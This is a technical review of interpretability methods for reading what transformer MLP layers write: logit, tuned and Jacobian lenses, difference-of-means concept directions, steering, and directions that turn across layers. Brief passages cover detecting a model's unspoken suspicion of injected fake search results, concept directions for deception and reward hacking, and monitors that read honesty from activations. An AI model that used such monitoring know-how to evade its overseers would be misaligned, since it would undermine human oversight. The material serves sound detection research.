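Only the differences between a write's scores affect the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. A write that gives 2 to "Berlin" and 0 to "Paris" multiplies the odds of "Berlin" over "Paris" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. It therefore makes sense to subtract the average score over the vocabulary. The lowest-scoring tokens are worth looking at as well as the highest, since a layer can also make a word less likely.

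The simple formula leaves out the final normalization, which complicates the addition. With GPT-2's LayerNorm, the exact logit for token $k$ is

$$\text{logit}_k = \sum_j \frac{u_k \cdot (\gamma \odot \bar{v}_j)}{\sigma} + u_k \cdot \beta$$

The vectors $v_j$ are the embedding, every attention output and every MLP write at that position. The bar means subtracting the average of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate. The normalization has a learned weight $\gamma$ and a learned bias $\beta$. The number $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final stream's coordinates, and every term must use the same $\sigma$.

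A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose earlier layers contributed (3, 0), the MLP writes (0, 4), and normalization simply divides a vector by its length. The total is (3, 4), which has length 5. For a token whose unembedding row is (1, 1), the scores are:

| | Earlier layers | MLP write | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both divided by the shared length, 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
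| Each divided by its own length | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The model's actual score is 1.4. Normalizing each part separately gives the wrong total and hides how large the parts are, so a negligible write of (0, 0.04) would also get a score of 1.

Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't change a single write's top words, because every score is divided by the same number. The learned weight and the subtraction of the average can change the order. Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens of GPT-2's output vectors with and without LayerNorm and found an average overlap of 64.5% (shared tokens divided by distinct tokens across both lists), which is about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30.

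The bias $\beta$ does not come from any layer, so it should be a separate term. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a blog post, reports a correlation of 0.656 between this term's score for a token and the logarithm of the token's frequency. Passing a single write through the full normalization, including the bias, could therefore make the layer appear to promote commas and other common tokens that the bias promotes.

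With $\sigma$ fixed, the scores correctly break down the final logits, but they don't predict what the logits would be without the write. In the example, a token with the unembedding row (1, 0) has a logit of 3/3 = 1 before the write and 3/5 = 0.6 after it. The write has no component along that row, so it contributes 0 in the breakdown, but it still lowers the logit by making the stream longer.

### Why early and middle layers read poorly

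The unembedding receives only the final stream. Later layers also use what an MLP layer in the middle of the network writes, and training doesn't force that layer to use directions that the unembedding would translate correctly. Suppose an early MLP layer writes the concept "spider" along (1, 0, 0), while the unembedding row for "spider" is (0, 1, 0). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of zero, even if a later layer detects the concept and uses it to produce "eight".

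In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured how far each layer's writes are from the model's final prediction. Oskin passed each write through the final normalization and unembedding to get one score per token, then took the angle between this list of scores and the model's final logits. At 0° the write promotes and suppresses tokens in the same proportions as the final prediction, and at 90° the two are unrelated.

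In 12-layer models, the angle for MLP writes averaged about 85° through most of the network, then fell over the last four layers to about 55° at the output (a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.09 to 0.57). Attention outputs stayed between 75° and 96° at every layer. The final answer was the logit lens's top token from layer 9.2 onward on average, but at 39% of positions it became the top token only at the last layer. When Oskin broke the answer's logit down with a shared normalization, the last few MLP layers supplied almost all of it, including about a third from the final one.

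The models are small, with 125 million parameters, and the averages come from the five of nine training runs that produced a usable model. The exact angles may well differ in larger models.

The angles between MLP writes and the final prediction show that most writes don't resemble the answer, so reading them for the answer will usually fail. The angles don't establish Oskin's claim that the unembedding throws away content off the axis of the answer, because they compare each write only with the final prediction. If a layer promotes "spider" on a prompt whose answer is "eight", its angle can be close to 90° and the logit lens would still find "spider". With 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, nearly every direction in the stream changes some token's score.

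Oskin also found that the directions for concepts turn by about 29° from each layer to the next. This explains more of the difficulty, because one fixed matrix can't correctly translate directions that change between layers. One rotation, fitted without using the concepts, predicts most of the movement ($R^2 = 0.93$, against 0.76 if one assumes that the directions don't change).

Oskin tried to train models whose layers are all readable, using a penalty that pushed each layer's logit-lens reading towards the final prediction. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 0.271 to 0.142. Fifteen runs with a second penalty, on the angle alone, produced six usable models, whose accuracy stayed near normal. But in these models the MLP layers together added 9,103 to the answer's logit and attention subtracted 8,113, whereas the MLP total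 in ordinary models was 255. A write can therefore score very high for a word but have little effect, because another layer cancels it.

### The tuned lens

If directions change between layers, one remedy is to learn a translation for each layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) leave the model unchanged and fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias $b_\ell$ for every layer $\ell$. Their lens replaces the stream $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before applying the final normalization and unembedding. They train the lens to minimize the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between its prediction and the model's final output. According to the project's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, the translation is necessary because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer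 to layer.

On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better and more reliably than the logit lens. But training the lens to predict that output is a drawback for reading concepts, because the lens can use anything in the stream that correlates with the output, even if the model hasn't computed the output yet.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports this problem in Anthropic's Claude models. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from just over a third of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the bias $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

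This matters even more for MLP writes. The bias doesn't belong to any one write, so a researcher who translates a single write should leave it out. In early layers, the remaining translation is almost the same as the logit lens.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also uses one matrix per layer, but Gurnee and colleagues calculate it from the model's response to small changes instead of training it to predict the output. A tiny change to the stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the later layers and changes the final stream at position $t$ and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. Let $f_{t'}$ be the final stream at position $t'$. The Jacobian $G_{t,t'} = \partial f_{t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ is a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final stream per unit of change in coordinate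 $j$ of the earlier one.

The lens uses the average of these matrices:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ t,\ t' \geq t}{\text{average}}\; G_{t,t'}$$

The average runs over starting positions, over the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like the model's training data. To read a stream vector $h_\ell$, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the usual last steps:

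$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives back the logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian over prompts separates what a direction generally stands for from what the model does with it on one prompt. Suppose a nudge along the direction for "spider" raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 on every prompt, and also raises the score of "eight" by 1 on the one in ten prompts that are questions about legs. A Jacobian from one of the legs prompts alone would make "eight" the top word. In the average, "spider" stays at 0.5 and "eight" drops to 0.1.

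Building the lens takes one backward pass per stream dimension for each prompt, which researchers can run in batches. Each reading then takes one extra matrix multiplication. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens built from as few as ten prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts helped modestly. The default lens for that model stops at the second-to-last layer's stream because including the last block sometimes made the readings noisier.

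### Applying the J-lens to a write

Because multiplication by $J_\ell$ is linear, the method extends to a single MLP write. If $h_\ell = x_{\text{mid}} + m$ is the stream just after the MLP layer, then

$$J_\ell h_\ell = J_\ell x_{\text{mid}} + J_\ell m$$

The second term, $J_\ell m$, is the write's share. To score it, one multiplies it by the learned weight of the final normalization, divides by the scale of the complete vector $J_\ell h_\ell$, and takes the dot product with each token's unembedding row. If the final normalization is LayerNorm, one first subtracts the mean of the entries of $J_\ell m$. As with the logit lens, the scale must be the same for every part, and any bias is a separate term.

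In the earlier example, the MLP wrote "spider" along (1, 0, 0) and the unembedding read it along (0, 1, 0). If later layers turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) on average, the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 0.5 before scaling, whereas the logit lens gave it 0.

The matrix has to start from the stream that already includes the write. Some code numbers the streams by each block's input and some by its output, so one can easily use a matrix from one layer too early. That matrix would include the average effect of passing the write through the MLP layer that produced it.

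Because the average covers later positions, a high score for a word now means that the write tends to make the model more likely to say that word, either as the next token or later in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that the J-lens can read any direction in the residual stream, including a single neuron's weights. They show readings for attention heads and sparse autoencoder features, but none for whole MLP writes. Geva and colleagues found whole writes nearly unreadable with the logit lens, partly because each one mixes so many neurons. The J-lens corrects for changing directions but not for this mixing. Until someone repeats the human ratings with the J-lens, including the random vectors, it's unclear how much more readable whole writes would be.

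### What the J-lens finds in Claude models

The published readings come from the accumulated residual stream. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked highly in the middle-layer readings of Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the stream's component for "spider" with one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. In tests on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70% of cases on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

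One of the clearest results came from the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 answered with 49. The J-lens ranked 21 highest about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers, the same order in which a person would calculate them by hand.

The readings can also include judgements that the model leaves out of its answer. In a safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and didn't mention them in its reply. At a position inside those results, the top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The reply alone didn't show whether the model had missed the results or distrusted them.

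To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts where they knew which unstated word the model should compute on the way to its answer. The J-lens found these words more reliably than the other two on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. When the task was to predict the model's next token, however, the tuned lens did best and the J-lens did worst.

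The researchers still consider the logit lens very useful in practice, particularly in later layers, where its results agree with those of the J-lens. It needs no preparation, so it is a reasonable first method to try on MLP writes in those layers.

### What the J-lens leaves out

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain few concepts that the model could put into words, or whether the average Jacobian fails to translate the ones they contain. The lens therefore reveals least about what the early MLP layers write, which is a serious gap. Even in later layers, the researchers can't make sense of some of the top words.

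The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot", which a reader could easily miss. A variant called the template lens avoids this problem for about 12,700 words chosen in advance. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages and corrected for how activations vary in general. The resulting vectors can detect "blackmail" as a whole, but like the tuned lens, they sometimes show the answer too early.

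A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a thought about how many legs a spider has, or from a sentence about eight people who broke their legs running from a spider.

The J-lens captures only a small share of the activity in the stream, but that share can strongly affect the model's answers. The researchers approximated each stream vector as a sum of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. This accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. When they split vectors for particular concepts in this way, the J-lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. But when they swapped that part for another item's, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector. These measurements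 are of the accumulated stream, and the J-lens share could be higher or lower for MLP writes.

The lens misses some information that the model uses. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines and broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires keeping track of line length, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same kind of passage. So a concept may be present in another form even when its word is missing from a reading.

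### Independent tests

Two independent tests of the J-lens led to opposite conclusions, largely because they measured different things. An online chapter, *The Jacobian lens*, reused the original paper's six prompt sets and found that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all of them. On the prompts with typos, the J-lens scored 0.781 and the logit lens 0.432, where 1 means always ranking the right word first. The chapter also confirms that roughly the first third of the layers is noisy.

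*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens recover the model's next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, where the two median ranks were 221 and 220. The blogger, a self-described beginner, got the same outcome when fitting the J-lens on 30 sequences and then on 150.

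This doesn't contradict the main claim about the J-lens, since the original researchers also found it worst at predicting the next token. The post didn't test whether the lens finds unstated intermediate words. It is harder to explain why the J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, since its average explicitly includes effects on later positions. This is possibly because a word the model is disposed to say at some point is often not one of the next five. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. There is therefore little evidence for the J-lens on small models, and anyone who uses it on one should first check it on prompts with a known intermediate word.

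The post has two practical lessons for fitting and testing a lens. One is that leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, probably because the extreme vectors at the first tokens distort the average Jacobian. The other is that a lens can score well without reading anything, because common tokens are often correct, and looking at its top words exposes this quickly. The J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers once the blogger kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, but its top choices were commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different tokens across all 60 prompts.

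### Describing a whole state in sentences

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation vector in sentences instead of a ranked list of tokens. One model, the verbalizer, turns the vector into text, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Researchers train the two together, so a description scores well if it helps the reconstructor. Such text can express relations and multi-word concepts that the J-lens can't. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that the verbalizer can learn to include claims with no basis in the activation, because the reconstructor can adapt to use them. They also tested both methods with an automated auditor, which had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on two. The autoencoder had an advantage because the correct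 answers came from earlier work with natural language autoencoders.

These autoencoders describe the accumulated stream, so they can't show which layer wrote a concept. Giving the verbalizer a single MLP write doesn't solve this. Like a sparse autoencoder trained on the stream, the verbalizer learned from complete states, so it may give meaningless results for a write. Comparing descriptions from just before and just after the MLP layer is also unreliable, because they may differ only in the verbalizer's choice of words. Descriptions can't be subtracted the way token scores can. On a fixed scale, the scores after the layer minus the scores before it are exactly the write's scores.

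## How can one find the layers that write a given concept?

Translating a layer's write into words shows whatever it contains, but researchers often want to know which layers write a particular concept, such as honesty. To find those layers, they need a direction for the concept and a measurement of how much each layer adds along it.

### From contrasting texts to a layer profile

The procedure has five steps:

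1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, such as honest and deceptive versions of the same stories. The second set matters as much as the first. Calm stories compared with anxious ones give a different direction from calm stories compared with angry ones.
2. Run the model on every text and record the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP writes at every layer. Average each of these over the tokens of a text, then over the texts in each set.
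3. At each layer, subtract the second set's average stream from the first set's. The result is the difference-of-means direction at that layer.
4. Check the direction on new texts by taking its dot product with each text's average stream. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a random text from the first set gets a higher value than a random text from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
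5. Subtract the averages of each attention output and each MLP write in the same way, and take the dot product of every resulting vector with the concept direction.

A trained probe could also supply a direction in step 3, but it would suit step 5 less well because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the one along which the model writes it, as the "cat" and "happy" example showed. The difference of means is the average change in the stream, and it splits exactly into the contributions of each layer.

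### Splitting the direction into writes

For one token, the stream that enters block $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{b<\ell} (a_b + m_b)$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_b$ the attention output of block $b$ and $m_b$ its MLP write. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so subtracting one set's averages from the other's gives

$$v_\ell = \Delta e + \sum_{b<\ell} (\Delta a_b + \Delta m_b)$$

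Here $\Delta$ is the average over the first set minus the average over the second. The equation is exact even though the layers are nonlinear. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) further splits each attention output into one term per head. According to *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026), the split into attention and MLP terms works for both ordinary blocks and parallel ones like Pythia's.

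To turn each vector into one number, let $v$ be the direction after the last block. The share of block $b$'s MLP layer is then

$$\text{share}_b = \frac{\Delta m_b \cdot v}{v \cdot v}$$

The embedding, the attention layers and the MLP layers have shares that sum to 1. If `mlp_a` and `mlp_b` hold the token-averaged writes for the two sets (texts × layers × stream width), the calculation takes two lines:

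```python
dm = mlp_a.mean(0) - mlp_b.mean(0)   # layers x stream width
share = dm @ v / (v @ v)             # one number per MLP layer
```

The table works through a model with two blocks whose final direction has length 2.5:

| | Contribution along the final direction | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Block 1, attention | +0.3 | 12% | 0.8 |
| Block 1, MLP | −0.4 | −16% | 0.4 |
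| Block 2, attention | +0.4 | 16% | 0.8 |
| Block 2, MLP | +1.7 | 68% | 2.5 |

The MLP layer in block 2 contributes about two thirds of the final difference, while the one in block 1 reduces it. The embedding contributes 20%, purely because the two sets use different words.

The layer where a probe scores best may not be the layer that writes the concept. A probe's score depends on the size of the gap between the two sets relative to how much the texts within each set vary. Suppose the values along this direction have a standard deviation of 0.1 at the embedding, 0.1 after block 1 and 1 after block 2. The gap is then 5 standard deviations at the embedding, 4 after block 1 and 2.5 after block 2. A probe along this direction would work best on the embedding, even though the last MLP layer writes most of the final gap. A layer can also improve a probe's score without writing the concept, by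 making the texts in each set more alike.

The differences $\Delta m_b$ can also be decoded into words. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) suggests running the model on two matched inputs and applying the unembedding to the difference between the two writes. The subtraction cancels whatever the writes share, and what remains is often legible, whereas Geva and colleagues found whole MLP writes nearly unreadable with the logit lens. Repeating this at every position shows whether the distinction first appears at the word that differs or at a later one.

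### Directions for 1,036 concepts

In October 2026, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues published *From Stories to Features*, the largest study to follow this procedure. They built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. Each pair needed only a one- or two-sentence description. For "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", for example, the description was that one agent works towards the intended objective while another exploits the reward system to get credit without achieving it.

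Two language models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, a total of 2,072,000, for about $500. The stories cover five languages and ten genres, including diaries and news reports. Each story has a counterpart with the same set-up and characters, so subtraction should cancel most things other than the concept. The researchers ran the stories through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens, skipping the first 50.

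They found that a direction can classify texts well even when it is computed from too few stories to be estimated reliably. With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC on held-out stories was already 0.81–0.93, depending on the model, but two directions computed from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories, the AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and the similarity to 0.91–0.93. Directions from two halves of the full set had a similarity of 0.994–0.995. Before measuring writes along a direction, one should therefore check the similarity between directions computed from different stories as well as the AUROC.

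The directions also generalized to kinds of stories they were not derived from. When the researchers held out a whole language, genre or story-writing model and tested the directions on it, the median AUROC was at least 0.993.

The concepts were harder to identify in ordinary text. For each side of each pair, the researchers took the 128 highest-scoring texts from a sample of 128,000 chat exchanges, did the same with web passages, and had another language model judge the marked phrases. That model confirmed the concept in about half of the texts. Some concepts are rare, so a sample may not contain 128 real examples. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model family. Still, a high value along a direction is far from proof that a text expresses the concept.

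### Where MLP layers oppose and support a concept

Scherbakov and colleagues used the decomposition to find out why middle layers are the best place to read and steer concepts. For 259 of the pairs, with 8 English stories per side, they recorded every attention output and MLP write and calculated the median share for each block. As a check, they added up all the terms and recovered each direction to within 1%.

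Each MLP write in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 blocks numbered from 0, was measured in two ways. The first used the concept direction as it entered the block. MLP layers wrote against this direction in blocks 8 to 21 and along it from block 22 onward. The first three blocks also had large positive writes, but these mostly copied information about the input tokens. The second measurement used the direction after the last block, and the change from negative to positive writes came earlier, at block 19.

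Llama and Gemma show the same change of sign along the final direction:

| Model | Blocks | MLP writes oppose the concept | First supporting block | Best layer for a probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9–18 | 19 | 23 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5–14 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 15–22 | 23 | 24 | 22 |

In all three models, the change comes about halfway through the network (47% to 55% of the depth).

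Using only 8 stories per side is a weakness, because the study's own measurements show that two directions built from so few stories can differ a lot, although matched English stories are probably less noisy than the mixed samples in that test. Using the same stories for the direction and the writes also counts chance differences between the stories as contributions. Computing the direction from one half of the stories and the writes from the other would be cleaner. But the pattern in Qwen held up when Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 1,036 pairs, so noise in a few concepts is unlikely to explain it.

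Two further experiments suggest that MLP layers in the middle of the network shrink everything about a story, including the parts that have nothing to do with the concept. The first compared the contrast between two matched stories with the situation they share, computed as the average of the two sides minus the average of all stories. At block 10 of Qwen3-8B, the MLP shares for the two directions were practically the same, at −0.096 and −0.098.

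In the second experiment, the researchers added a small step along one direction to an MLP layer's input and measured how its output changed along that direction. At block 10, the MLP layer cancelled about 19% of a step along a typical concept direction and 34% of a step along a random one. The more the stream normally varied along a direction, the less of the step the MLP layer cancelled, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.88 in most of the blocks tested. So the middle MLP layers seem to damp most directions, but to damp concept directions less than random ones because the stream varies more along them.

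Attention was more selective. At block 19, its share was 0.176 for the contrast and 0.105 for the shared situation, so it is a better candidate than the MLP layers for a part of the model that singles out the concept. Up to layer 18, the total attention and MLP contributions to the contrast pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.72. Eliasof also found that attention and MLP layers have opposite effects, but on effective rank, which doesn't involve concept directions.

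### Can the writes predict where steering works?

Steering means adding a concept direction to the stream while the model writes, to push its answer towards the concept. In all three models, the layer where this expressed the concept best was within one block of the point where the MLP writes changed sign. To predict results at other layers too, Scherbakov and colleagues calculated a score for adding the direction at layer $r$:

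$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_{b=r}^{B-1} \max(0, m_b)\; s_{r,b}$$

Here $B$ is the number of blocks and $m_b$ is the median share of block $b$'s MLP layer, with negative values counted as zero. The factor $s_{r,b}$ estimates how much of the added direction survives until block $b$. It starts at 1 for $b = r$, and each block from $r$ to $b-1$ multiplies it by one plus that block's growth rate. The growth rate $g_b$ is $m_b$ divided by the total share that attention and MLP layers have written before block $b$ (or by 0.02 if that total is smaller). The middle MLP layers shrink a direction that is added too early, while a direction added too late misses some of the layers that would have strengthened it.

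Although nothing in this score was fitted to the steering results, its rank correlation with the judged results was 0.93 for Qwen, 0.91 for Llama and 0.96 for Gemma. The predicted best layers were 19, 15 and 23, and the actual ones were 19, 14 and 22. This match is weaker evidence than the correlations, because the researchers only tested the middle third of each network, and guessing the midpoint of the tested layers (18, 16 and 21) would never have been more than two layers off. It would help to compare the correlations with those of a simple curve that peaks at half depth.

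"Best" here also refers only to how strongly a response expressed the concept, because the judge ignored whether the text was coherent. At the strength used for this comparison, 47% of Qwen's responses were highly repetitive when the researchers steered towards the second concept in each pair.

### Is it the concept or just its vocabulary?

Matched stories still use different words. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories where someone admits it and in none of the others. For each pair, Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier based only on which words and two-word phrases appeared in a story, and the median AUROC was 0.986. The near-perfect scores of the concept directions on held-out stories therefore don't show that the directions capture anything beyond vocabulary.

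The researchers tested this more directly on ten pairs in Qwen3-8B. For each side of a pair, they picked the 30 most distinctive words and replaced them throughout the stories with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place". They then recomputed the direction. For eight of the ten pairs, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The similarity was 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". When they replaced 60 other words instead, the similarity was 0.98 or higher for every pair.

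So most of these directions don't depend on a few telltale words. They could still depend on vocabulary more broadly, since a story about apologizing without the word "sorry" will probably contain other words associated with apologies. A stricter test would keep replacing words until the word classifier failed and then check whether the direction still worked.

The language of the stories also matters a little. In Qwen, the difference between two matched Mandarin stories was usually recognizable as coming from a Mandarin pair. But the shift specific to Mandarin was only 9–12% as long as the concept direction, so most of the direction was common to all five languages.

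### A map of concepts shared across models

To compare directions across models, Scherbakov and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of the 1,036 directions within each model, then checked whether concepts that were close together in one model were also close in another. Directions from different models can't be compared coordinate by coordinate, because the streams have different sizes and their coordinates have no fixed meaning.

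For the median concept, the rank correlation between its lists of similarities in two models was 0.987. Agreement was lowest for procedural concepts, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868. The concepts also fall into recognizable families, including "warmth and care", "honesty and owning up" and "hiding and deflecting". The paper gives the number of families as 25 in one place and 30 in another, so the exact count is unreliable. Concepts in the same family had average similarities of about 0.35 to 0.76 in each model, compared with 0.07 for random groups of the same size.

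The agreement between the three models is high, but their directions all came from the same stories. If two concepts have similar stories, every model is likely to produce similar directions for them. The agreement would be more convincing if each model's directions came from a separate set of stories.

Two models can organize concepts in nearly the same way while the logit lens returns quite different words for them. When the researchers passed the same concept's direction through each model's own unembedding, two models typically shared only about one of their top 20 words.

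The map also shows that concept directions overlap, which makes it harder to find the layers that write one particular concept. In Qwen, the direction from coldness to warmth has a similarity of 0.943 with the one from indifference to empathy. Six shared directions account for about two thirds of the typical concept's squared length, and the largest runs roughly from bad to good, so a layer that appears to write honesty may only be writing "good". Two simple precautions are to compare the concept's profile with those of unrelated concepts and to recompute it after removing the shared directions.

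### Directions that turn with depth

So far, the search has treated a concept as having one direction, or one per layer. If these directions differ a lot, the choice between them matters. James Henry, an independent researcher, examines this in detail in two papers, both of which appeared in corrected second versions in August 2026.

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, objects to the habit of picking the single layer where a concept is easiest to read, because this records the peak of a process and ignores how the model got there. The paper covers 7 concepts in 35 models, with 250 pairs of texts per concept and readings from the last token. At each layer it measures separation:

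$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_+ + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_-)}}$$

Separation is the distance between the average stream vectors of the two sets, divided by a typical distance between an individual text's vector and its own set's average. It resembles the ratio of gap to spread in the two-block example. Two other measures describe how separation develops. Velocity is the smoothed change in separation from one layer to the next, and coherence is the share of all variation in the stream that lies along its strongest direction.

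Separation often peaks at several depths. Henry divides the network at the low points between peaks and calls each part a concept allocation zone. In Pythia-1.4B, separation for temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12. In 34 cases where a concept had more than one peak in a model, Henry compared the directions at a shallow and a deep peak. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept, so quite different directions separate the same two sets of texts at the two depths.

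The zones themselves are weaker evidence. They cover every layer by construction, so we learn little about the model from finding one. None of the framework's seven predictions was supported in this paper. One was that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models, but the median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05. It rose to 0.43 when Henry chose each concept's main peak in another way, so the result depends too much on that choice to settle whether the order is similar.

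The companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), measures how far a concept's direction turns within a zone. Henry followed 17 concepts through 29 base models (493 combinations). The directions at the start and end of a zone had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73°. Some difference would appear even if nothing turned, because each direction is an estimate. When Henry split the texts in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer, the two directions had a similarity of about 0.97 in seven models.

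The comparison somewhat overstates how much the directions turn. Henry measured the 0.97 at the peaks, where directions are easiest to estimate, and the directions at the start of a zone are noisier. The average also depends on where the zones begin and end, since a direction can turn further across a wide zone. The largest change from one layer to the next depends less on those boundaries, and it still averaged about 52°. Oskin found a typical turn of 29° per layer in small models, which is independent evidence that directions move.

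An eighth model, Gemma 2 2B, had a split-half similarity of only 0.76, so even 250 pairs of texts can be too few for some models, at least when the readings come from a single token.

Henry originally argued that the best place to read a concept is the "handoff layer", just after a zone ends and its direction settles, but later withdrew the claim and concluded that the advantage came from depth. The test removed the concept's direction from the stream and measured how much separation remained at the last layer. Removal worked better at handoff layers than at the peaks in 341 of 493 cases (69%). But handoff layers are never earlier than the peaks, so depth alone could explain the difference. A first control seemed to rule this out, with removal at handoff layers working better in 94.5% of the cases it covered, but it compared removal at several layers with removal at just one. When both sides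 used the same number of layers at similar depths, removal at handoff layers worked better only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

These retractions make the papers more trustworthy as a record of what failed, but almost everything in them comes from one person's texts and code. The best supported finding is that the directions turn. The zones and handoff layers have not yet been shown to work better than simply choosing later layers.

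An older approach did not require choosing concepts in advance. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at all layers together, mostly with Pythia models. For a single token, most features were active at only one layer, although the team had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the stream carries information forward. Across many tokens, the same feature could be active at several layers. A feature's spread over layers on one token was only about 1% to 10% of its overall spread.

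A change in a concept's direction between layers would explain this, because a feature with a fixed direction would no longer match the concept. But when Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to align the layers first, the results were broadly similar. The autoencoder's design could also contribute, because it keeps only the 32 strongest features for each vector. A feature can drop out when others become stronger, even if its own strength hasn't changed. Whether neurons keep their meaning from layer to layer is a separate question.

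### A fixed or a moving reference direction?

Because directions turn, the same MLP write can count for or against a concept. Suppose the difference between the two sets of texts is (2, 0) when it reaches an MLP layer. The layer adds (−0.5, 1), and later layers bring the final difference to (1, 3). Measured against the direction that entered the layer, the share is

$$\frac{(-0.5, 1)\cdot(2, 0)}{(2, 0)\cdot(2, 0)} = -0.25$$

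so the layer appears to weaken the concept by a quarter. Measured against the final direction, it is

$$\frac{(-0.5, 1)\cdot(1, 3)}{(1, 3)\cdot(1, 3)} = +0.25$$

and the layer supplies a quarter of the result. Both are correct. The layer partly erased the old direction while building the new one. This is probably what happens in blocks 19 to 21 of Qwen3-8B, where the typical MLP write opposes the current direction and supports the final one.

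A moving reference shows whether a layer strengthens or weakens the existing difference, but its values don't add up to a meaningful total because each layer is measured against a different reference. A fixed reference gives shares that sum to 1, so it is better for dividing up credit, but it undervalues early layers. In the example, the model had written (2, 0) before this MLP layer. That was the entire difference at that point, yet it receives only 20% of the final credit. Later layers may have needed those early writes to produce the final direction, which the shares can't show.

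The fixed reference can come from a layer before the last one, since the stream at the last layer largely serves to predict the next token. If a monitoring system reads honesty from the stream entering block 20, the natural reference is the honesty direction there, and only the embedding and blocks 0 to 19 can contribute to that reading. A researcher without such a target should report both kinds of profile and say which layers change sign between them.

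## Which parts of an MLP layer carry a concept?

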